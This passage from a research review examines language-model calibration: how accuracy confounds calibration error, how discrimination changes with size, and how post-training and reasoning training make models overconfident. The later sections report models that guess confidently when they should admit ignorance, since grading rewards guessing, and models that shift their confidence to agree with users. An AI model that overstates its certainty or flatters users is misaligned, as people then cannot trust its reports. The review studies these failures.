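Each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by $0.01 \times (1 - r + w)$. For a model with $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.7$, ten more points of accuracy lower ECE by 0.08. If right answers get at least as much confidence as wrong ones on average, higher accuracy alone can't lower ECE by more than the rise in accuracy. As a rough test, any larger fall in a reported result must come partly from a change in the confidence itself.

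The Brier score also changes linearly with accuracy in this case, but AUROC stays the same because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a broader version of the same suspicion in *Safetywashing*, asking whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined each model's results on twelve ability tests into one capability score, then measured how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score across models. Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences correlated with capability at 79% and 62%. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the preference benchmarks behaved much like additional ability tests. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains in ability as progress on safety.

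For models that differ only in accuracy, this method would make the Brier score look like an ability test, but not AUROC. But a correlation between two scores doesn't show how much of a gain would remain if accuracy were equal. That requires controlling for accuracy.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), LLaMA 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They tested factual knowledge with TriviaQA and FreshQA, and expert knowledge and reasoning with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and part of LiveBench. They measured confidence using stated confidence, P(True), and self-consistency, which is the share of ten attempts that gave the same answer as the first.

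Three methods equalised the two models' accuracy. The strictest keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which left 55% to 93% of the questions, depending on the pair and the dataset. The second keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger Qwen model got 71.7% right and the smaller one 41.4%, so each right answer from the larger model counts 41.4/71.7 = 0.58 times and each wrong one 58.6/28.3 = 2.07 times. The third pools both models' answers and has each model judge all of them.

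The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for these two Qwen models on TriviaQA.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Questions with the same outcome | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Reweighted answers | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared pool of answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model's clear lead disappears when the researchers compare the same outcomes, and after reweighting the larger model is clearly behind. On TriviaQA, the larger LLaMA model led the smaller one by 0.110 before reweighting, but afterward the two were almost level, at 0.299 and 0.295.

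Yang and colleagues define a reversal as a case where the model with the better score before control has the worse score after it. In the size comparisons, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the type of confidence, the calibration measure and the control. Three pairs on five datasets make 15 comparisons, so the highest rate is eight of 15. The rate averaged about 35% on the knowledge datasets and 37% on the reasoning datasets.

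They also compared each model with itself, turning long written reasoning before the answer on or off, or setting it to high or low effort. Reversals were at least as common here. The highest rate was 65%, for self-consistency with a shared pool of answers, and the averages were 33% on knowledge and 45% on reasoning. For stated confidence, the rate reached 60% under reweighting. So part of the better calibration that researchers have credited to reasoning probably comes from getting more answers right.

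Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, pooling the size pairs and the reasoning pairs, the accuracy gap between two models had a correlation of -0.67 with the gap in their ECE (95% confidence interval -0.81 to -0.45). Reversals were much rarer when accuracy differed by less than ten percentage points, but they did not become steadily more common as the gap grew further.

Many individual reversals are uncertain. Yang and colleagues found 265 in 720 comparisons, but only 122 of them remained reversals in at least 95% of 2,000 random resamples of the questions. On TriviaQA and FreshQA, the controlled scores listed for the GPT-OSS size comparison are the same as those listed for the comparison of high and low reasoning effort. The researchers seem to have matched each model with its own low-effort version instead of with the other size. The larger model appears to keep its lead in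 stated confidence on TriviaQA, but this apparent mismatch makes the result weak evidence of a real gain.

A smaller experiment suggests that the pattern isn't limited to questions with a single right answer. The two Qwen models wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems, and estimated what share of the tests each program would pass. The larger model's programs passed 53.2% of the tests on average and the smaller one's 31.7%. The larger model's ECE was 0.080 lower than the smaller model's before reweighting and 0.085 higher after.

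### What the controls can and can't show

Yang and colleagues claim that uncontrolled scores mix the quality of a model's confidence with how often the model is right. They say their results do not show that larger models, or models that reason at length, are poorly calibrated. They tested only open models. They recommend reading the three controls together because each has its own weakness.

Reweighting can make a strong, well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, while another is right half the time and always gives 50%. Both have an ECE of zero. If a researcher reweights the first model's answers to match the second's 50% accuracy, the first model's ECE rises to 0.40. The original score is the relevant one for someone using the model on questions like the original ones.

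For forecasts, the reweighted score instead estimates how well calibrated the model would be if it failed more often but its confidence on right answers and on wrong answers did not change. This is a pessimistic case, because a model might lower its confidence on harder tasks. Only results on harder tasks can show whether it would.

A shared pool of answers has the opposite bias. A model that knows the capital of Australia can easily reject a wrong answer to that question, even if it has no insight into its own reliability. The larger Qwen model's lead on the shared TriviaQA answers may therefore reflect more knowledge of trivia. The same applies to Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 finding that larger models were better judges of any given set of answers. That finding shows a real and useful gain in error detection, but it doesn't separate knowing about the world from knowing one's own limits.

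### Does discrimination improve with size?

Because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, it gives a better first check of premise 2. In Shen's study, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5. In the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC rose from 0.522 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.655 at 14 billion on ARC-Challenge, and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. No model scored higher than 0.655 on either test.

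Shen then measured what share of a model's answers a person could accept without checking if at most 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong, with a statistical guarantee based on 200 test questions. Only three of 22 combinations of model and test met the 20% limit with that guarantee, and none met a 10% limit. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer 99.8% of ARC-Challenge questions unchecked, mainly because its accuracy there was 91.8%. On TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 78.5%, it could answer only 43.6% unchecked.

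*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. It scored confidence in nine ways, including P(True) and the probabilities of the words in the answer. The table shows each model's best AUROC across all methods. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1.

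| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.670 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Gemma 4, about 4B | 0.734 | 0.697 | 0.696 |
| Ministral 3, 3B | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.736 |

GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral on all three tests, but on two of them its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Ministral's did. On MMLU, AUROC was highest for the smallest model and lowest for the largest ones. The researchers conclude that larger models are more accurate but roughly the same at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

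Their study is weak evidence on its own. The five models come from five families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. Picking the best of nine methods for each model after seeing the results also inflates every model's score. GPT-OSS graded all the answers, including its own. Its P(True) was no better than chance on any of the three tests, although the probabilities of its words gave an AUROC of 0.743 on MedMCQA. For P(True), the models judged whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a "no" did not necessarily mean the answer was wrong.

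A flat AUROC also doesn't show that the ability to judge answers has stopped improving. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models make subtler mistakes, so a model may have to judge better just to keep the same score. But people who rely on a model's confidence need it to identify that model's own wrong answers, and a flat AUROC means larger models' confidence does this no better than smaller models'. If discrimination is flat over the tested sizes, there is no upward trend to extend to future systems.

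Some early evidence even suggested that more accurate models have worse self-knowledge. Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions and measured the fraction of uncertainty about whether an answer was right that the model's word probabilities removed. In earlier versions of his paper, the models' ranking on this measure was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy, a correlation of -1.00. He then found that his automatic scorer had marked many right answers as wrong when they appeared inside a longer sentence. For one model, it had missed 53% of the answers that people judged correct.

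With corrected labels, the correlation was -0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link. Four models of similar size could not have shown the effect of scale anyway. The correction does show that a grading error can look like a difference in self-knowledge when it affects some models more than others.

### Studies that still find a gain

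Other 2026 results do show a gain that accuracy can't fully explain. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters decide whether students' answers to three sets of science questions met the marking criteria. Using stated confidence, they compared the average of the three smaller models with that of the four larger ones.

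| Dataset | Rise in accuracy | Fall in ECE | AUROC, smaller models | AUROC, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.593 | 0.612 |
| SciEntsBank | 0.034 | 0.087 | 0.588 | 0.639 |
| Beetle | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.570 | 0.635 |

On SciEntsBank and Beetle, ECE fell by at least about twice as much as accuracy rose. By the formula above, higher accuracy alone could not have caused so large a drop, so the larger models' confidence must have changed too. AUROC also rose on all three datasets. On SciEntsBank, the share of grades that a school could accept while keeping errors under 10% rose from 9.4% to 31%.

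The gain depended on the confidence measure. When confidence was instead the probability of the word "yes" or "no", AUROC rose with model size on all three datasets, but ECE got worse on two. With self-consistency, AUROC fell slightly on all three. The larger and smaller groups also contain different mixtures of model families, so size isn't the only difference between them.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven models from five families, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters. Larger models mostly did better on ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, as in earlier studies, but the gains were weaker. They suggest that earlier studies often looked only at particular types of confidence. They also used their own measures of whether confidence stays the same when someone rewords the prompt or the answer, and whether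 it changes when the answer's meaning changes. Scores on these measures improved mildly with size, and inconsistently across models and methods.

The last of these measures bears most directly on premise 2. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor that uses the difficulty of each question but not the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, better than any model in the studies by Shen and by Kapikiran and colleagues. So a model can improve its ECE and AUROC just by getting better at recognising hard questions.

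In their experiments, stated confidence hardly responded when the answer's meaning changed. On a scale where 0 means no response, it scored 0.03 on SciQ (science questions) and 0.07 on PopQA (factual questions). P(True) responded more, scoring 0.18 and 0.25. If larger models improve because they have a better sense of which questions are hard, the improvement will carry over to future tasks only as far as they can also recognise difficulty there.

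## What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues found their gains mainly in base models, but most people use models that have gone through post-training. Premise 3 of the extrapolation argument is that the gains persist after post-training. However, post-training usually makes calibration worse, because it generally doesn't reward accurate probabilities the way text prediction does.

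### Why text prediction favours calibration

The logarithmic penalty that models face when they learn to predict text is called log loss. Suppose that a particular word comes next in 70% of many similar passages, and the model gives it 90%. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the average penalty is

$$-0.7\ln 0.9 - 0.3\ln 0.1 \approx 0.765.$$

If the model gave the word 70%, the average penalty would be 0.611, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the 90% down towards 70%.

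Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to whole texts. Take all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Let $m$ be the share of the model's total probability that goes to this group, and let $f$ be the share of real text that belongs to it. Now multiply the probability of every text in the group by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. The loss becomes

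$$L(s) = L(1) - f\ln s + \ln(1 - m + sm),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $m - f$. If the model gives the group 30% of its probability but only 20% of real text belongs there, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training can still improve the model until the two shares match. A model that has finished training, and is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment, should therefore be close to calibrated at that threshold.

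### What log loss does not guarantee

This argument is about averages over the training text. A model could be overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history, and the two errors could cancel within one group. Kalai and colleagues point out that matching the shares at a single threshold is a weaker condition than low expected calibration error.

Training also does not correct probabilities for questions unlike those in the training text. For example, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare enough in training text to cause errors in some models.

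Calibration on whole answers is another gap, because a model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect good calibration unless the model could see the answer options.

Even a well-calibrated text predictor makes false statements. If its training text never gives someone's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability over the possible dates. Giving each date about 0.3% is reasonable, but the model still writes one date as though it were a fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after training on text prediction should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

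Some loss of calibration to the training text is desirable. An assistant that says "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday no longer matches the frequencies in that text, but it is more honest. For self-knowledge, the loss that matters is in how well the model's confidence in its answers matches their accuracy.

### How ratings concentrate probability

For reinforcement learning, developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply. If one reply would score 0.8 and another 0.7, the language model maximises its reward by always giving the first and putting no probability on the second, even if the second is sometimes right.

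Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting probability of reply $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable distribution is

$$\pi(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model assigns two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first answer's reward is one point higher, and $\beta = 0.5$. The first answer's probability rises to about 92%. That figure combines the starting model's estimate with the strength of a preference, so there is no reason to expect the answer to be right 92% of the time. A weaker penalty would push the probability closer to 100%.

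According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit that preference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes two earlier studies of the mechanism. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour confident replies, whether or not the replies are correct. Xiao and colleagues blame "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that may be correct.

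### The temperature repair

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the poor calibration of their models trained with human feedback by changing one number, the temperature.

Raising the temperature to $T$ means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a model gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 67%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The order of the options stays the same, but the model becomes less confident in its top choice. The same temperature worked on three evaluations.

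The formula above suggests why adjusting a single number, the temperature, could be enough. Suppose the reward is higher for answers to which the base model already gave higher probability, so that $r(y) = k\ln p_0(y)$ for some positive constant $k$. Then the trained model's probabilities are proportional to $p_0(y)^{1 + k/\beta}$, which is sharper than the original distribution, and a temperature of $1 + k/\beta$ restores the original exactly. Real rewards won't fit this pattern exactly. If they favour some answers for their tone, for example, no single temperature can undo the effect. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that this adjustment could not repair.

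A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included a chart, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. It was much more capable than the Anthropic models, so greater ability had not prevented the loss of calibration. The chart covers only one model and one question format, and it does not measure discrimination.

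### Base and post-trained versions of the same model

Newer studies compare open models whose developers have released both the base and post-trained versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six such pairs on MMLU, using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. The post-trained results in the table use a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies.

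| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Brier, base | Brier, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
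| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in every pair, but so did calibration error, from an average of 0.062 to 0.220. The chat template accounts for about 0.027 of that increase, and the training for the rest. Higher accuracy alone would have lowered an overconfident model's error, so the confidence must have become worse.

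Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they scored all four options, but a model that is right 58% of the time can't get a Brier score of 0.416 that way. The scores seem to cover only the option each model chose. If so, all six base models scored better than they would have by always forecasting their own average accuracy, but after post-training only the two Llama models did.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows its Gemma 3 results.

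| Gemma 3 model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The base models' average confidence must have risen with accuracy as the models grew, because the two can differ by no more than the models' ECE. If the post-trained models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was 80% for the smallest and between 93% and 96% for the three larger ones, even though the accuracy of those three ranged from 30% to 48%. Calibration was also much worse after post-training in the study's three Qwen2.5 pairs, where post-trained ECE rose from 0.33 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.45 at 7 billion.

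This matters for extrapolating calibration gains to larger models. Among the post-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the larger one in each family has the lower calibration error. But calibration error falls by less than accuracy rises for Llama, and by almost the same amount for Qwen and Gemma. Higher accuracy could therefore explain nearly all of the drop in calibration error, much as it did for the small models in Shen's study.

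Post-training also worsened calibration when models were asked for their confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four answer options in turn, using P(True), stated percentages and phrases such as "very high". With all three methods, all six models had a higher ECE after post-training than their base versions. With stated percentages, the average ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.61. A model that always gave 100% would have scored 0.75, because only one option in four was right. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B scored 0.71, which means it was often nearly certain of answers that contradicted one another.

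### Models trust their own answers more

Part of this overconfidence comes from the conversation format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in answers shown as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. The effect varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points.

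Post-trained models seem to trust text more when the chat template marks it as their own. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it lowered the average ECE by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.26 for phrases, with no retraining. This part of the calibration error therefore does not come from a loss of knowledge.

### Whether post-training also damages discrimination

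Post-training clearly makes models overconfident. It would be a more serious problem for premise 3 if post-training also made a model's confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because relabelling confidence levels cannot recover information they no longer contain.

The temperature repair is some evidence that discrimination survives post-training. If post-training had left a model giving 97% to its chosen option on every question, a temperature of 2.5 would turn every 97% into about 67%, which would be well calibrated only on tests where the model got about 67% right. A single temperature would be unlikely to work on three evaluations unless the model's confidence still varied with how likely it was to be right. But this evidence comes from one early training method, and the researchers did not expect the result to hold for all later methods.

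Other changes are harder to undo. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 by asking the same questions in different words. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's, which suggests that post-training made the model more sensitive to phrasing. The base model was well calibrated even on single phrasings. Adjusting the temperature can't remove this sensitivity, because it treats every phrasing the same.

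*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models trained with human feedback adjust their confidence to agree with the user. A model could then be more confident in a wrong answer the user likes than in a right answer the user doubts. This would worsen AUROC as well as calibration.

The best test would measure AUROC for the same model on the same questions before and after post-training, controlling for accuracy. Calibration error and Brier scores alone can't distinguish a change in confidence level from a loss of information about which answers are right. The evidence so far supports a weaker version of premise 3. Much of that information probably survives ordinary post-training, but users can't take the model's confidence at face value, and that confidence now depends partly on wording and on who seems to hold an opinion.

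### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer another reason why post-trained models express too little doubt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their 2025 argument that appeared in *Nature*, they compare models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, since even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average.

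"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests of language models. Nine of them mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it had higher accuracy but made more than three times as many mistakes. When both models were told to make their best guess because there was no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

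These tests affect models indirectly. Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they can end up with models that guess even if they never deliberately reward guessing. A model could also follow this incentive while correctly assigning its guess a low probability of being right. The argument therefore explains why models answer when they should decline better than it explains why their internal probabilities become overconfident.

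Making models larger won't remove the incentive to guess under right-or-wrong grading. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its research, points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered by any model. There will always be questions where guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. For a chosen threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

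$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only above the threshold. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say it doesn't know. The 2025 version gives the penalty for this threshold as 2 points, which is a misprint, because a 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

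| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

A single threshold is a limited test of self-knowledge. At 75%, a model that can't tell a 76% chance from a 99% chance loses nothing, because it should answer either way. Testing at many thresholds is stricter. An equivalent version of the rule gives $t$ points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. If $t$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a model answers whenever its confidence $p$ exceeds $t$, its average score on a question is

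$$cp + \frac{1-p^2}{2} = \frac{1 + c - (p-c)^2}{2},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the Brier score for that question. Grading at every threshold therefore rewards both being right and having accurate confidence.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether this kind of grading would encourage developers to reduce errors. They had four commercial models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. The table shows average scores with and without this check, first under ordinary right-or-wrong grading and then under a stated rule that deducts one point for each wrong answer.

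| Model | Usual grading, no check | Usual grading, with check | Stated penalty, no check | Stated penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced mistakes in every model. It lowered every score under the usual grading but raised every score under the stated penalty. A developer who cared only about the score would therefore adopt the check only under the penalty.

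The same experiment shows the limits of telling models the rules. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the check, all four had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models overestimated their chances even though they had been told exactly when to decline, so their overconfidence is not just a sensible response to exams that reward guessing.

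Users rarely specify how sure a model should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary grading is closer to real use in this respect. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. Their rule recognises only right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so it gives no credit for a useful hedge such as "probably 1912, but check". The rule also needs a grader who knows the right answer, and they note that automatic graders sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics, which again rewards bluffing.

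Scoring that penalizes wrong answers has had limited adoption. Several human exams have used it, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Among AI developers, Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a threshold they consider better than the usual zero but not suitable for every situation. In September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still attributed the damage from post-training partly to developers generally not measuring calibration.

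## What reasoning training does to calibration and abstention

Premise 3 also requires self-knowledge to survive reasoning training, the reinforcement learning on checkable problems that produces reasoning models. The evidence is more divided than for ordinary post-training. Some studies find that reasoning training makes models more confident in their wrong answers and less willing to decline a question. Others find that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models do. Both can be right because the training gives no credit for doubt but also teaches models to write long chains of reasoning, which give them more evidence about whether their answers are right.

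### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours confidence

A widely used algorithm for this training is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It gives each attempt at a problem 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, then works out how far each reward $R_i$ lies from the average $\bar{R}$ for the group of attempts, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

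Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. An attempt ending in "I don't know" would also get −0.58, so training would discourage it as much as a confident mistake. If all eight attempts fail, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Under this reward, no group of attempts trains a model to decline.

Under such a reward, any probability the model gives to a wrong answer lowers the expected reward, so the best solution puts all the probability on correct replies. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim that it always goes to a single correct reply, which is too strong because spreading it over several correct replies earns just as much. Training toward this solution does no harm on problems the model has learned to solve, where it becomes both right and sure, but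 it does harm if the model is just as sure of its wrong answers to new problems.

### Confidence during training

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with its long-thinking mode turned off. The model's average confidence, calculated from the probabilities of its words, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. These figures are averages over five sets of maths problems.

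| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Word probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Calibration error fell on both measures, but only by about 0.06, while accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Higher accuracy alone could have lowered the error by nearly 0.11, so the model's confidence became less realistic. AUROC fell on both measures, ending close to chance for stated confidence. That loss is more serious because relabelling the confidence levels can't undo it.

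In a similar experiment, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) started from a base model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. The model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as a model with that accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence.

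Calibration also worsened on six kinds of question that were not part of the training. ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, while accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, so the comparison needs no further control for accuracy.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, offer a mathematical explanation for the loss of discrimination. They measure confidence by perplexity, which is low when a model finds its own words predictable. Let $s$ be the average log-probability of the words in an attempt, so that a higher $s$ means a more fluent attempt. They show that GRPO's update pushes up the average, over pairs of attempts at the same question, of

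$$t = (s_1 - s_2)(R_1 - R_2).$$

For a pair with one right and one wrong attempt, $t$ is the margin by which the right one is more fluent. AUROC depends only on whether the margin is positive, but GRPO also rewards its size. If three such pairs have margins of 1, 1 and −0.2, the total is 1.8 and the model ranks two of the three correctly. If the margins change to 5, −0.5 and −0.5, the total rises to 4, but the model ranks only one pair correctly. Training can therefore increase GRPO's objective while discrimination gets worse.

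This proves that GRPO doesn't protect discrimination, not that it must damage it. In experiments with Qwen2.5 maths models, though, AUROC fell steadily as accuracy rose. The researchers think GRPO made both right and wrong attempts more fluent. Their AUROC compares different attempts at the same question, so it can't show whether a model still distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't.

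### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared finished reasoning models with ordinary chat models and found the opposite. It tested six reasoning models built on four families of about 32 billion parameters, and asked each model to choose one of ten confidence levels. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better than its ordinary counterpart on every measure of confidence.

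Two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical scores in every column, so one row is probably a mistaken copy of the other. The remaining models still support the conclusion. On the factual questions in NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% compared with 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 compared with 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 compared with 0.643). Higher accuracy therefore can't explain these improvements.

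Yoon and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain by cutting off the models' reasoning at different points and asking for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they wrote more, while the ordinary models' confidence did not consistently become more accurate.

With its full reasoning, one model had an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.782 on TriviaQA. When the researchers removed the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had reversed, leaving only a direct path to the answer, ECE rose to 0.161 and AUROC fell to 0.734, although accuracy stayed the same. Removing only the model's assessment of its own confidence had a much smaller effect. The useful evidence about confidence therefore seems to come from the model's work on the question rather than its comments on its own certainty.

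Non-reasoning models can also benefit from reasoning at length. With three examples of long reasoning in the prompt and no extra training, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, so much of the advantage of reasoning models comes from thinking at length. The advantage also grew with model size, which supports extrapolating it to larger models, but forcing models to think even longer did not reliably help.

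*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps used to make many open reasoning models. In the imitation step, a chat model learns from reasoning that a stronger model wrote. In the reinforcement step, the resulting model goes through reasoning training itself. The table follows one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through both steps, using its stated confidence. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

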